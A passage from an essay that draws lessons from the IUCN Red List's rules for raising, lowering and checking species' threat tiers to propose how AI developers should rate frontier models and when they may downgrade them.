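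IUCN asks assessors not to list a species as Extinct, the highest tier, on suspicion alone, even though the rule on uplisting might seem to require it. It asks this because donors and governments seldom protect a species they believe is extinct. People assumed the Cebu flowerpecker, a small Philippine bird, was extinct because they thought its island had no forest left. Observers found it again in 1992, 86 years after the previous record and at least 40 years after others had reached that conclusion. Conservationists call this mistake the Romeo Error, after Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead.

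Since 2008, assessors have been able to tag a Critically Endangered species as Possibly Extinct, which keeps it in a threatened tier. In 2019 IUCN added a method for estimating the probability of extinction with two models. IUCN recommends the tag when the probability is at least 0.5, and the Extinct category when it is at least 0.9.

The first model estimates the probability of extinction from threats. An assessor might be 95 per cent sure that introduced rats would have wiped out a bird wherever they reached it, and 90 per cent sure that they reached its whole range. The probability of extinction is then 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. The second model uses the dates of past records and of unsuccessful searches. If a search covered 60 per cent of the habitat, with an 80 per cent chance of recording the bird there and a 95 per cent chance of identifying it correctly, its chance of finding a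 surviving bird was 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 46 per cent. One unsuccessful search of this kind is weak evidence of extinction, but several together can be strong evidence.

When the models disagree and are about equally uncertain, IUCN recommends following the lower probability. So if the second model gave 0.95 for this bird, it would still be Possibly Extinct. This caution makes the Red List undercount extinctions. The slender-billed curlew, a migratory shorebird, was last recorded in Morocco in 1995, but IUCN didn't move it to Extinct until October 2025.

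As a precaution, IUCN will list a species as threatened even when the evidence is uncertain, but it requires strong evidence before listing one as extinct. Both policies make it less likely that a species loses protection by mistake. An AI scheme should copy that principle rather than a simple rule of "up quickly, down slowly", which would list species as extinct too quickly because extinction is the top category.

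### Five downlistings

| Species | Change | Main evidence | Main objection or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant panda | Endangered to Vulnerable, 2016 | A Chinese survey found 1,864 wild pandas, 17 per cent more than the previous one | Many populations are small and isolated |
| Snow leopard | Endangered to Vulnerable, 2017 | New estimates put the number of mature cats above 2,500 | Surveys had covered very little of the range |
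| Green turtle | Endangered to Least Concern, October 2025 | Numbers have risen about 28 per cent since the 1970s | The species is still far below its historical numbers |
| Sei whale | Endangered to Vulnerable, December 2026 | Numbers have probably tripled since the 1970s | They may be 50 to 70 per cent below the 1956 level |
| Arabian oryx | Vulnerable to Near Threatened, December 2026 | More than 1,200 mature animals live in the wild | This is not far above the limit of 1,000 for Vulnerable |

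China's forestry administration opposed the panda's downlisting, citing the isolated populations and warning that relaxing conservation work could cause irreversible losses. Its warning was more about how people would react to the lower tier than about whether that tier was correct. A population of the panda's size is Endangered under criterion C only if it is declining, and the surveys showed an increase. In 2021 Chinese officials themselves said wild pandas were no longer endangered. The dispute is unusual from an AI perspective because the body responsible for the animals wanted the higher rating.

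The snow leopard dispute was about the data. The Snow Leopard Trust, a conservation charity, argued that researchers had surveyed less than 2 per cent of the cat's range, often in its best habitat, and that extrapolating from those areas would exaggerate the total. The assessors thought earlier estimates had been too low, not that snow leopards had become more common. The change in category was therefore a correction and should not raise the Red List Index. Euronews' *‘Conservation works’* (2026) fairly presents the whale and the oryx as species that have recovered, but the same headline would have been wrong for the snow leopard.

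The green turtle moved down three tiers at once, to Least Concern, after an increase of only 28 per cent. A species can be badly depleted and still be Least Concern if it is widespread and numerous. When IUCN announced the change, it made the depletion clear and also reported several years of falling hatchling production in the Southwest Pacific, which has the world's largest nesting site. One global tier can't show that some populations are recovering while another is in trouble.

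The sei whale's tier depends on which part of criterion A applies. A population reduction of 50 to 70 per cent is enough for Endangered under A2 but only for Vulnerable under A1. Whaling caused the decline and has ended across most of the range, so the new tier, Vulnerable, fits A1.

The whale's tier could also fall further without any more recovery. The comparison with 1956 implies a window of about 70 years. In 2046 that window would begin in 1976, when there were around 15,000 mature whales, so a population still at today's 45,000 would count as a threefold increase. AI developers should avoid a rule that can lower a tier this way, because the passage of time since launch does not make a dangerous model safer.

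### Delisting when the tier has legal force

IUCN waits five years before it moves a species to a lower tier, and the move does not directly end any protection. When the US Fish and Wildlife Service delists a recovered species, however, the Endangered Species Act's bans on killing, harming and trading it no longer apply, and federal agencies no longer have to consult the service about projects that might threaten it. The service must then work with the states to monitor the species for at least five years, and can relist it, by emergency rule if necessary.

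Monitoring after a move to a lower tier works only if someone can react before the damage is done. The federal government ended protection for grey wolves across most of the United States in January 2021. The following month, hunters in Wisconsin killed 218 wolves in less than three days, although the state had set a quota of 119 for licensed hunters. A federal court restored protection in many states a year later.

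AI tiers are more like the American list than the Red List, because a lower tier can remove safeguards. Some of the consequences would be just as hard to undo. A company can switch a filter back on within hours, but it can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. AI schemes therefore need a check before moving a case to a lower tier and monitoring afterward.

### Existing rules for AI models

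Anthropic's current policy includes a promise that affects downgrades. For models that can help people with a basic technical background make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it may change the details of its protections but will "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". This prevents the company from weakening the protections overall while models remain over the threshold. It does not settle what should happen if Anthropic decides that a particular model was never over the threshold.

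The EU AI Act lets a provider ask for a reassessment six months after the European Commission designates its model as having systemic risk. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Each request must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. Unlike the IUCN's rules, the Act doesn't require the model to have stayed below a threshold for a set time.

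Developers can also loosen safeguards without lowering a tier. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals allows this, and OpenAI expects to reduce the friction that Astra's safeguards cause. Removing an area such as persuasion from a framework changes the scheme rather than the rating of one model.

The Red List entry for a species shows its current tier, its earlier tiers and the reason for the latest change. No common register lists AI models' tiers with the date and reason for each change, so outsiders can't easily tell how often companies have lowered a model's tier. This matters most for precautionary ratings. For example, a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic ever confirmed or changed Claude Opus 4's precautionary rating has no standard entry to check.

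### What could justify a downgrade

A species can move to a lower Red List category because its population recovers, but a finished model's abilities don't fade. If anything, people get more out of a model over time as they find better prompts and connect it to better tools. A move to a lower capability tier will therefore nearly always mean that the earlier rating was too high, which IUCN would call a non-genuine change. A developer could retrain a model to remove dangerous knowledge, but the result is a new model and needs its own assessment. Waiting five years before lowering a capability tier is pointless, because there is no fluctuating population to watch.

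Better tests are the best reason to lower a capability tier. A laboratory trial might show that people who wrote excellent plans with a model's help still couldn't carry them out. IUCN would correct a tier set too high by mistake at once, but AI developers need a stricter procedure because the company that claims to have found the error also profits from the correction. It could run ten new tests and publish only the one with the lowest score. A new result should count only if the test can detect the ability in a model that has it, and the developer should have to explain why the older evidence was misleading.

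**Stronger defences in society** can reduce risk while a model's capability stays the same. Software companies might fix flaws so quickly that a model good at finding them gave attackers little advantage, or firms that make DNA to order might screen every request for dangerous sequences. This genuine change in risk could justify lighter safeguards, but it should not change a tier that describes what the model can do. The defences also have to reach the people at risk, because a browser fix protects only those who install it, and attackers will look for those who haven't. Defences can also weaken when budgets are cut, so a waiting period makes more sense here than for a corrected test result.

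If only the developer holds the weights, withdrawing a model removes most of the risk from ordinary users, but the risks from theft and from use inside the company remain. Withdrawal achieves much less if the developer has published the weights, because other people keep their copies. Treating such a model as gone would be the AI version of the Romeo Error. A separate label, such as "withdrawn, formerly Critical", would be more accurate than a lower tier and would remind the developer to keep guarding the weights.

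A fourth reason for lowering a model's tier, that newer models have overtaken it, is weak. An attacker would normally prefer the better model, but if every developer lowered its older models' tiers whenever a rival released something stronger, they could remove safeguards from many models that were still just as dangerous. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, prevents this.

### A draft rule

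The following rule combines IUCN's asymmetry with American-style monitoring. The periods and the percentage are placeholders.

1. **Raising a tier.** The developer raises a model's tier and applies the stronger safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule the higher tier out.
2. **Lowering a capability tier.** The developer may do this only if new evidence shows that the earlier rating was wrong. Its assessors must be at least 90 per cent sure that the model is below the threshold on every indicator, and an outside team must reach the same tier without first seeing the developer's answer.
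3. **Relaxing safeguards because of outside defences.** The capability tier stays the same. The defences must have worked for at least six months, and an outside body must confirm that they protect the people most at risk.
4. **Withdrawing a model.** The developer keeps the old tier on record and continues to protect the weights.
5. **Removing safeguards in stages.** Vetted users get the less restricted model first, and the developer monitors their use for 90 days before it extends access. It restores the safeguards within a day if it finds evidence against the downgrade. It does not publish the weights for at least a year.
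6. **Recording the reason.** The developer publishes the old tier, the new tier and one main reason. If the reason is an error, it also corrects the model's earlier tier, so that nobody counts the change as progress in safety.

The second condition needs an exception for missing data, or a single test that can't be run could block every correction. If the developer can't measure one indicator, the outside team should decide whether the others are enough. Renaming a model should not restart any part of the process, just as a species keeps its history when biologists rename it.

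Claude Opus 4 is a good test of the rule because Anthropic placed it under ASL-3 as a precaution. In the planning trial, the model multiplied people's scores by about 2.5, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8. Much of the range is above that limit, so the rule would not allow a downgrade on this evidence.

A bigger version of the same trial probably wouldn't help. If the average scores with and without the model stayed the same, the margin on each would have to shrink from 13 points to less than 2 before the whole range fell below 2.8. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so Anthropic would need about fifty times as many people. (Combining both extremes exaggerates the range, so the true figure would be lower, but still large.)

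A better test could justify a lower tier. Suppose a trial closer to real laboratory work gave average scores of 45 per cent with the model and 25 per cent without it, a multiple of 1.8. Margins of about 6.5 points would then be enough, but achieving them would take roughly four times as many participants as a trial with 13-point margins. If the other indicators agreed and an outside team reached the same conclusion, Anthropic could lower the tier and begin removing the protections. Anthropic would also correct the rating from May 2025. The original decision would not have been a mistake, because Anthropic had said openly that it was acting without a firm answer.

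A rule this strict could make developers reluctant to give a model a high tier in the first place. Anthropic's old policy already created that incentive, and making the tier hard to leave would strengthen it. Having outsiders decide the original tier would reduce the problem, as would making a high tier less burdensome for legitimate users. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already include classifier exemptions for trusted users, so a vaccine researcher can get fuller access while the model keeps its tier. If most complaints about a precautionary rating come from such users, granting more exemptions would help them sooner than a downgrade would.

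## Checking whether the top tiers are overfilled

A tier that is easy to enter and hard to leave will tend to fill up. Category inflation means that high tiers hold more cases than the actual risks warrant. A tier can be crowded without being inflated. If half the world's frog species were dying out, a Red List with half of all frogs in the threatened tiers would be accurate. To show inflation, a critic needs evidence about risk that doesn't come from the tiers.

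### How a tier can become inflated

Precaution is the most obvious cause of overfilling. Webb (2000), in *Risk of extinction and categories of endangerment*, points out that a cautious scientist avoids reading too much into the data, whereas a cautious conservationist may prefer to exaggerate a risk because doing so could lead to more action. If assessors put most borderline species in the higher tier, that tier will include some that a neutral assessor would have placed lower.

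IUCN's rule that the highest tier stands has a similar effect, because it lets errors accumulate upwards.

Biologists can also fill a tier by splitting one species into several. Suppose 12,000 mature parrots of one species live on six islands, 2,000 on each, and their numbers are falling slowly. The population is too large for criterion C, so the parrot is not threatened. If biologists then classify each island's parrots as a separate species, each of the six has fewer than 2,500 mature individuals, a continuing decline and all its members in one population. All six are then Endangered, although the total number of parrots is the same. Georgina Mace, who had led the work on the Red List criteria, warned with Nick Isaac and James Mallet in *Taxonomic inflation* (2004) that many "new" species were old subspecies that biologists had reclassified as species. The six listings are still correct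 if the parrots are separate species, because losing one island's birds would then be an extinction. But the longer list does not mean that parrots are doing worse.

The last possible cause is money and influence. According to Discover's *The World's Endangered Species List Is Endangered*, people use the Red List to raise money for conservation and to lobby governments. A charity can probably raise more for a Critically Endangered animal than for a Vulnerable one, and some assessors depend on such money for their research. Companies that trade in a species have an interest in a lower listing. It is hard to measure either bias, though people can easily allege it. A dispute over a sea turtle involved nearly all of the possible causes above.

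### The hawksbill turtle

People have hunted hawksbill turtles for thousands of years for their patterned shell, known as tortoiseshell. IUCN listed the species as Endangered in 1968 and moved it to Critically Endangered in 1996, on the advice of its Marine Turtle Specialist Group. After a challenge to the new listing, Meylan and Donnelly (1999) set out the group's official reasons in *Status Justification for Listing the Hawksbill Turtle (Eretmochelys imbricata) as Critically Endangered*.

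Meylan and Donnelly estimated a turtle generation at 35 years, so they had to show a decline of at least 80 per cent over three generations, or 105 years. Biologists began counting turtles on nesting beaches only in the mid-1950s. For the first six decades, Meylan and Donnelly relied on historical accounts and trade records, converting the weight of shell into numbers of turtles at about one kilogram per adult. They found only five regional populations with more than 1,000 females still nesting each year. An earlier review had judged the species depleted or declining in 56 of the 65 places with usable information, although the evidence of decline was good in only 18 of them.

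The same document states that "the species is not expected to become extinct in the foreseeable future". Nicholas Mrosovsky, a zoologist at the University of Toronto who had once chaired IUCN's turtle panel, compared this with the definition of Critically Endangered, which at the time of the listing was "an extremely high risk of extinction in the wild in the immediate future". Times Higher Education's *List of species under threat 'flawed'* (2003) reports that he wanted the whole system overhauled or replaced, perhaps under another organisation.

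Mrosovsky also thought the problem had been growing for decades. *The Chelonian Emperor has no Clothes*, Seminoff's (2005) review of Mrosovsky's report, repeats his example of the word "Endangered". In 1968 it applied to species "in immediate danger of extinction", but by 1979 the definition no longer included "immediate". Mrosovsky concluded that the Critically Endangered category had become "debased".

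Webb, an Australian crocodile specialist, had already tested the listing in another way. He and his co-author, Elvira Carrillo, looked for any realistic course of events that could wipe out each of six long-lived reptile species worldwide within 10 years or within 50 to 100. They checked threats such as habitat loss, hunting, disease and small population size, individually and sometimes in combination.

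| Species | Realistic route to global extinction within 100 years | Red List tier at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Western swamp turtle | Possible | Critically Endangered |
| Chinese alligator | Possible | Critically Endangered |
| Hawksbill turtle | None found | Critically Endangered |
| Olive ridley turtle | None found | Endangered |
| American crocodile | None found | Vulnerable |
| Saltwater crocodile | None found | Least Concern |

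Webb and Carrillo accepted that hawksbills might have declined by 80 per cent in many countries. But they calculated from nest counts that Australia, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico alone had more than 50,000 adults, and perhaps ten times as many young turtles. Several populations were growing. The Chinese alligator was in the same tier, with fewer than 50 adults in the wild.

The saltwater crocodile shows that assessors didn't apply the criteria evenly. According to Webb and Carrillo, it had probably declined by 80 to 90 per cent in most of the countries where it lives, enough to qualify as Critically Endangered under the criteria as written. Its assessors instead placed it in Least Concern, which was a sensible description of its risk.

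This study calls for caution because Webb and Carrillo left out new diseases, inbreeding and complicated chains of events, and assumed that conservation laws would remain at least as effective as they were. Leaving out such surprises meant the study would find fewer routes to extinction. Carrillo also worked at the research centre of Cuba's fisheries ministry, and Cuba had asked in 1997 for an exception to the international ban on the tortoiseshell trade (Rhodin and Pritchard 1999). The nest counts may be accurate, but Cuba would have benefited from a lower tier.

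The argument continued in 2008. Webb again used the hawksbill as his example in *The Dilemma of Accuracy in IUCN Red List Categories* (2008). *The path from grey literature to Red Lists* (Mrosovsky and Godfrey, 2008) objected that the listing relied on unpublished reports that outsiders couldn't get. *Seeing past the red* (Godfrey and Godley, 2008) argued that something was "fundamentally wrong" with a system that could give the same rating to a species with millions of members in one ocean and a species with a handful. It urged the specialist group to stop making global assessments under the existing criteria.

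### The case for the hawksbill listing

Meylan and Donnelly defended the listing, arguing that biologists had underestimated the decline because they began studying hawksbills after centuries of hunting and took the depleted numbers they found as normal. A recent increase from a very low level may also be small compared with what the species has lost. Bjorndal (1999), in *Conservation of hawksbill sea turtles*, likewise argued that people had been slow to recognise how badly the species was doing.

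A second reply is that evidence of harm can lag the harm by decades. Counts of nesting females leave out young turtles, which may need 30 years or more to mature. If people take nearly all the eggs on a beach, the number of nesting females can look healthy for three decades while the younger generations disappear. Seminoff and Shanker (2008), in *Marine turtles and IUCN Red Listing*, call this a "population time-bomb". An assessor who waited for adult numbers to fall would act far too late. Conversely, a beach that hunters have emptied may recover if many young turtles are still at sea.

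Defenders can also point out that a global total can hide regional losses. Female hawksbills return to nest in the region where they hatched, so turtles from Australia won't replace a lost Caribbean population within any useful period.

These are good reasons to protect hawksbills, but most are weak evidence that the whole species could soon be extinct. The time-bomb is the exception, and it applies only where people are taking too many eggs or young turtles. Seminoff, who had assessed the green turtle for IUCN, wrote that any expert would struggle to argue that any sea turtle was on the brink of extinction. He disagreed with Mrosovsky on some details, such as whether the criteria allowed for differences in generation length.

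Criterion E offers a rough check. For a species with a generation as long as the hawksbill's, it requires at least a 50 per cent probability of extinction within 100 years for a Critically Endangered listing. Nobody involved seems to have claimed a probability that high for the hawksbill. The listing was therefore probably correct under criterion A but inflated if readers take the tier to mean what criterion E describes. The cause was more the use of past decline as a substitute for future risk than a failure to follow the rules. Seminoff and Shanker explain that assessors had little else to use because even the most depleted sea turtles are too numerous for criteria C and D, and a few wandering individuals can keep the range too wide for B.

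IUCN dropped "in the immediate future" from the definition in 2001, which removed the most obvious contradiction. It listed the hawksbill as Critically Endangered again in 2008, "amid much debate", according to The Conversation's *Australian endangered species hawksbill turtle*. That assessment was still current when Hays, Laloë and Seminoff (2025), in *Status, trends and conservation of global sea turtle populations*, found that sea turtles were generally recovering, with severe exceptions among leatherbacks. Under IUCN's ten-year rule, the hawksbill is long overdue for reassessment.

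A long window doesn't always exaggerate the danger. In July 2026 IUCN moved the gopher tortoise from Vulnerable to Critically Endangered because of a decline of about 80 per cent over 120 years. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *International Assessment Finds Gopher Tortoise Is Critically Endangered* (2026), the assessment also cites research predicting a further loss of 69 to 91 per cent over the next two generations, and no monitored population is growing. The centre campaigns for the tortoise, but if those figures are right, the tortoise's past decline is a fair guide to its future, unlike the hawksbill's.

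### The charge that the list misses threatened species

Other critics think the threatened tiers contain too few species. In *Incorporating explicit geospatial data shows more species at risk of extinction than the current Red List* (2016), Natalia Ocampo-Peñuela and colleagues examined 586 forest bird species from six species-rich regions, including Madagascar, Sumatra and Brazil's Atlantic Forest. The Red List had 108 of them, or 18 per cent, in the threatened tiers. The researchers removed unforested land and land at the wrong elevation from each species' mapped range.

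This treatment shrinks every range, so a smaller range alone doesn't prove that a species belongs in a higher tier. If every range had shrunk by half, the species would have stayed in the same order. But the researchers found that the ranges shrank unevenly, and that many birds outside the threatened tiers had as little habitat left as birds inside them. They concluded that 210 species belonged in a higher tier, including 189 that were not listed as threatened. Moving those 189 would raise the share of species listed as threatened from 18 to about 51 per cent.

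The main reply is that, under IUCN's definitions, the threshold for extent of occurrence doesn't apply to habitat area. Suppose a bird has an extent of occurrence of 30,000 km², of which 8,000 km² is forest at the right elevation. The limit for Vulnerable under criterion B1 is 20,000 km², and it applies to the whole polygon, including unsuitable land. It would therefore be a mistake to list the bird because 8,000 is below 20,000. The habitat figure does give an upper limit for the area of occupancy, for which the Vulnerable threshold is 2,000 km². To be listed, the bird would also need to be in decline and meet the criterion's other conditions.

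That reply addresses the count of 210 better than it addresses the underlying complaint. If two birds have equally little forest and only one is listed as threatened, the assessors should be able to explain the difference. Sometimes they can, because one is declining faster or is hunted. In other cases the assessor may have used an old map, and habitat maps are an easy way to find those cases.

The marine ecologist Graham Edgar made a broader criticism in 2025, in *IUCN Red List criteria fail to recognise most threatened and extinct species*. His argument rests on species that few people monitor, such as many marine invertebrates. Without population counts, nobody can report a 50 per cent decline in a sea snail.

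Akçakaya and colleagues reply to such critics that assessors use criterion B, which needs no population counts, more than any other criterion, and that its share is growing. Under criterion A, assessors can infer a decline from satellite records of forest loss or from catch and trade figures. This works well for a forest beetle but less well in the sea, and Akçakaya and colleagues also call for better global data on disease, invasive species and direct exploitation. A species without such data may be listed as Data Deficient or not assessed at all, and either way it is missing from the threatened total.

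Thresholds can also suit one group of species but not another. Nowak (2009) quotes the Swedish ecologist Atte Komonen, who thought the thresholds were geared towards mammals. A thousand elephants might be a viable population, but a thousand beetles might all live in one tree. Craig Hilton-Taylor of IUCN's Red List Unit replied that the problems were real but that nobody had come up with a better system.

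Both criticisms could be true. The list may overstate the danger to widespread, long-lived animals that people have studied for a century and understate it for small, obscure species with tiny ranges. Those errors could cancel out in the total, but a donor choosing between a turtle and a snail would still overestimate the danger to the turtle and underestimate the danger to the snail.

### How researchers have tested the criteria

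Akçakaya and colleagues describe several ways of checking the criteria against something other than opinion. One is to apply them to the past. In a 2014 reconstruction of the passenger pigeon's decline, the ecologist Jessica Stanton asked what tier the bird would have been in if the criteria had existed in the nineteenth century. The criteria would have classified it as threatened long before it died out in the wild. The 2004 test with pairs of extinct and surviving species used the same idea.

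Another check uses simulated species:

1. Researchers build a realistic computer model of a population, with births, deaths, movement and a threat such as a changing climate.
2. They run it forward and apply the Red List criteria to the simulated population early in the run, using its size, recent decline and number of subpopulations.
3. They let the run continue and record whether the species dies out.
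4. They repeat this many times and compare the early tiers with the outcomes.

In simulation studies by David Keith, Stanton and others, the species that went extinct met the criteria for threatened status long before they died out. In further simulations, criterion A stayed reliable even when the data were very uncertain. Simulations are useful because the researcher knows the true outcome and nobody can rescue the species halfway through. But the results are only as reliable as the model, and the people who build such models share many assumptions with the people who wrote the criteria.

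Researchers have also compared Red List tiers with other ratings, including fisheries' assessments of fish stocks, and found fairly high agreement. Akçakaya and colleagues don't regard this agreement as conclusive, since two methods can have the same error.

Most of this evidence concerns missed extinctions, not false alarms. A scheme that listed every bird in North America as Endangered would also have caught the passenger pigeon. To test whether the top tiers are overfilled, researchers have to ask how many species in the threatened tiers would have survived anyway. The pairs test included survivors, but only 18. Simulations could answer the question more fully if researchers reported how often species in each tier survived to the end of the run, as well as how often the criteria caught those that went extinct.

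### Why survival does not refute a listing

A listing can change whether a species survives, so waiting to see which listed species die out may not show whether the listings were right. When IUCN lists a species as Critically Endangered, governments may protect its habitat and zoos may start to breed it. If it survives, the listing may have been wrong, or it may have been right and prompted a rescue.

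The western swamp turtle, for example, probably had fewer than 50 adults in the wild in 2000, and biologists were releasing captive-bred animals to support them. If the species survives to 2050, that alone won't show whether its tier exaggerated the danger or the breeding programme saved it.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying species that nobody tried to save, so the retrospective tests should use cases from before any public listing. Researchers can also compare listed species that received help with similar ones that didn't, although donors don't choose at random and may prefer species with a good chance of recovery.

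The same problem is worse for AI developers. If OpenAI places a model in its High tier, adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or there may have been no attack even without them. Few developers would release a model without safeguards to find out.

### How false alarms fill a tier

Even a good test can fill a tier mostly with false alarms if high-risk cases are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are high-risk, and a test catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. The tier would then contain about 48 high-risk cases and 95 false alarms.

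| | Truly high-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5 | 95 | 142.5 |
| Not flagged | 2.5 | 855 | 857.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 142.5 flags, 47.5 are correct, or one in three. The tier holds nearly three times as many cases as it should, even though the test misses very few of the cases that belong there.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common high-risk cases are. If 500 of the 1,000 cases were truly high-risk, the same test would flag 475 of them along with 50 others, and about 90 per cent of the flags would be right. So a test that works well on a few leading AI models could produce mostly false alarms if a regulator ran it on every small model that hobbyists publish.

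A scheme that knows its error rates can correct the total. If *f* is the share of cases flagged, *s* the share of true cases the test catches and *a* the share of other cases it wrongly flags, then the true share is:

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*) = (0.1425 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.05

This recovers the number of true cases, 50 in 1,000, but doesn't identify which ones they are. It also requires good estimates of both error rates, which neither the Red List nor any AI scheme has.

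A tier with many false alarms can still be worth having. Suppose a stricter test catches 80 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It would flag 59 cases, 40 of them correctly. Compared with the first test, it avoids 76 false alarms but misses 7.5 more true cases, so the first test raises about ten extra false alarms for each extra true case it catches. If a missed case does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the first test is the better choice. Such a ratio is more plausible for pathogens than for fraud. Akçakaya and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new Red List criterion to weigh both kinds of error, because a rule that caught every species at risk might also list many that face almost no risk.

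### AI models in the upper tiers

A count of AI models by tier has to rely on each company's own announcements. The table covers main releases from May 2025 to February 2026, when Anthropic stopped using ASL labels for future abilities. It leaves out some OpenAI variants.

| Company and tier | In the tier | Below it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 |
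| OpenAI, High in at least one area | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5's reasoning model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex | The two gpt-oss models |

At least ten models were therefore in one of these tiers within nine months of the first. Google's tier had fewer models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had set off only the cybersecurity alert, but Google also used a different standard.

The tiers still separated large models from small ones. Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku 4.5, stayed out of ASL-3, and OpenAI concluded that its open-weight gpt-oss models fell short of High even after it had retrained them for dangerous tasks. But the tiers no longer separated each company's most capable models from one another. Every Opus model from Opus 4 onwards was under ASL-3, so a buyer or an official could not learn from the label how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.

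That doesn't prove inflation, because the models were getting more capable and a threshold that calls for safeguards should apply to every model that crosses it. But several of these ratings were precautionary, including those of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and their developers never published a firm answer on whether the models had crossed the threshold. Without those answers, the share of the ten that belong in their tier could be one in three or nine in ten.

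Splitting can inflate this count, as it can with species. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 belong to the same family and came out within weeks of each other. If a developer releases five variants of one model, the number of models at High rises by five, though the danger may hardly change. Anyone who follows these totals should count families as well as variants, and say which count they are using.

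OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, which made the top of its scale somewhat useful again. Before that, readers could not tell from the tiers whether a model had just crossed the High threshold or was close to the Critical one.

### Fixed compute thresholds

A threshold on training compute fills up for a simpler reason, which is that developers use more compute over time. Very few models had reached the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations while lawmakers were negotiating the text in 2023. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed exceeded the threshold.

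The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose developers release 30 notable models each year, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of training compute, with the largest using 100 times as much as the smallest. Suppose also that the largest training run starts at twice the legal threshold and grows fivefold a year.

| Year | Largest training run | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> | Models within a factor of 10 of the largest |
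|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | about 25 | 15 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 30 | 15 |

By the fourth year the threshold covers everything, so it no longer picks out the frontier models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, finds the same pattern in a proper forecast. It projects between 103 and 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028. A relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 a year.

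The relative version keeps the tier small but doesn't track danger. A model would drop out of it when a rival trained something bigger, even if its own abilities hadn't changed. The fixed version at least treats equal amounts of compute equally. But developers keep learning to get more ability out of the same compute, so a model just below the line in 2028 may be far more dangerous than one just above it in 2023. A compute tier can therefore include many harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones. That is tolerable for choosing which models to examine more closely, but it makes the tier a poor basis for deciding which ones need costly safeguards.

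### What developers gain and lose from a high rating

Developers have a reason to rate their models low, because a high rating brings expensive safeguards and delays. But a high rating also advertises the model, since one that could break into hardened systems is presumably good at ordinary programming too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and critics accused it of using the danger for publicity. It released the full model that November.

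The balance between these incentives probably depends on whether the company has already built the safeguards. Placing the first model in a tier is expensive because the company has to develop new classifiers and security. For the next model, using the same protections probably costs less than running a trial to show that it doesn't need them, so it is cheaper to put that model in the tier too. This would explain why Anthropic's other leading models followed Opus 4 into ASL-3 so soon, but rising capability would explain it equally well.

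Companies have the opposite incentive for a tier whose safeguards don't exist yet, so we should expect overfilling in the tier that a company already knows how to handle and underfilling in the one above. A company may also do some of the work required by the next tier without conceding that it has crossed the threshold. If a model crossed the lower of Anthropic's AI research thresholds, the company would have to make a case about the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It had promised such reports for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is better than relying on a difficult judgement alone, but it also means that outsiders can't tell from an empty tier how close the company thinks it is to the threshold.

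### Evidence that a tier is too full or too empty

The absence of disasters is very weak evidence that an AI tier is too full. If 12 models have each been in use for a year without a catastrophe, each model's yearly chance of causing one could still be as high as 22 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.78<sup>12</sup> is about 0.05. Even a 1 per cent yearly chance would be intolerable, and ruling that out would take about 300 model-years without a catastrophe.

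A better approach is to retest the models with a more demanding method. An outside team could take ten models from the tier and ten from just below it, switch off the safeguards and have volunteers use them for realistic but harmless tasks. If only four of the first ten met the threshold, the tier would look overfull. If three of the second ten met it, the tier would also be missing models that belong there. With so few models the estimates would be rough (four out of ten is compatible with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent), but they would be better than having none, as is the case now.

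Models with published weights provide another check, because people who download the weights can remove most safeguards. Harm from these models is therefore closer to a test of capability alone. Suppose such a model matched Opus 4 on every biology test, and investigators found over several years that nobody who tried to misuse it got further than they would have with a search engine. That would be fair evidence that the threshold was too low. The evidence would be stronger if investigators could also study failed attempts, since successful attacks are too rare for a count of them to be informative.

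Evidence that a tier is too empty is usually easier to recognise. Clear examples would be a real attack that relied mainly on a model rated below the threshold, or outside testers getting much higher scores from a model than its developer did. Anthropic's 2024 review of its first year under the policy found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Rerunning the old tests with those techniques would show whether it was right. Whenever testers find a better method, a developer could also use it to retest every model it has rated below a threshold.

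## Changing the criteria without losing comparability

Retesting old models with a better method improves the evidence without changing the threshold. Changing the threshold can move models between tiers even if nobody has learned anything new about them. IUCN limits this problem by rarely changing the rules that define its tiers, but it regularly updates the instructions for applying them.

### A fixed standard and changing guidelines

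IUCN has kept its standard (the Red List categories, criteria and thresholds) the same since 2001, but has updated its guidelines for measuring the quantities in the criteria 16 times. Akçakaya and colleagues explain that a new standard could make past assessments hard to compare with later ones and would affect every system that borrows the criteria. More than 100 countries have published national Red Lists, often based on IUCN's criteria, and governments have used these data to decide which species to protect by law.

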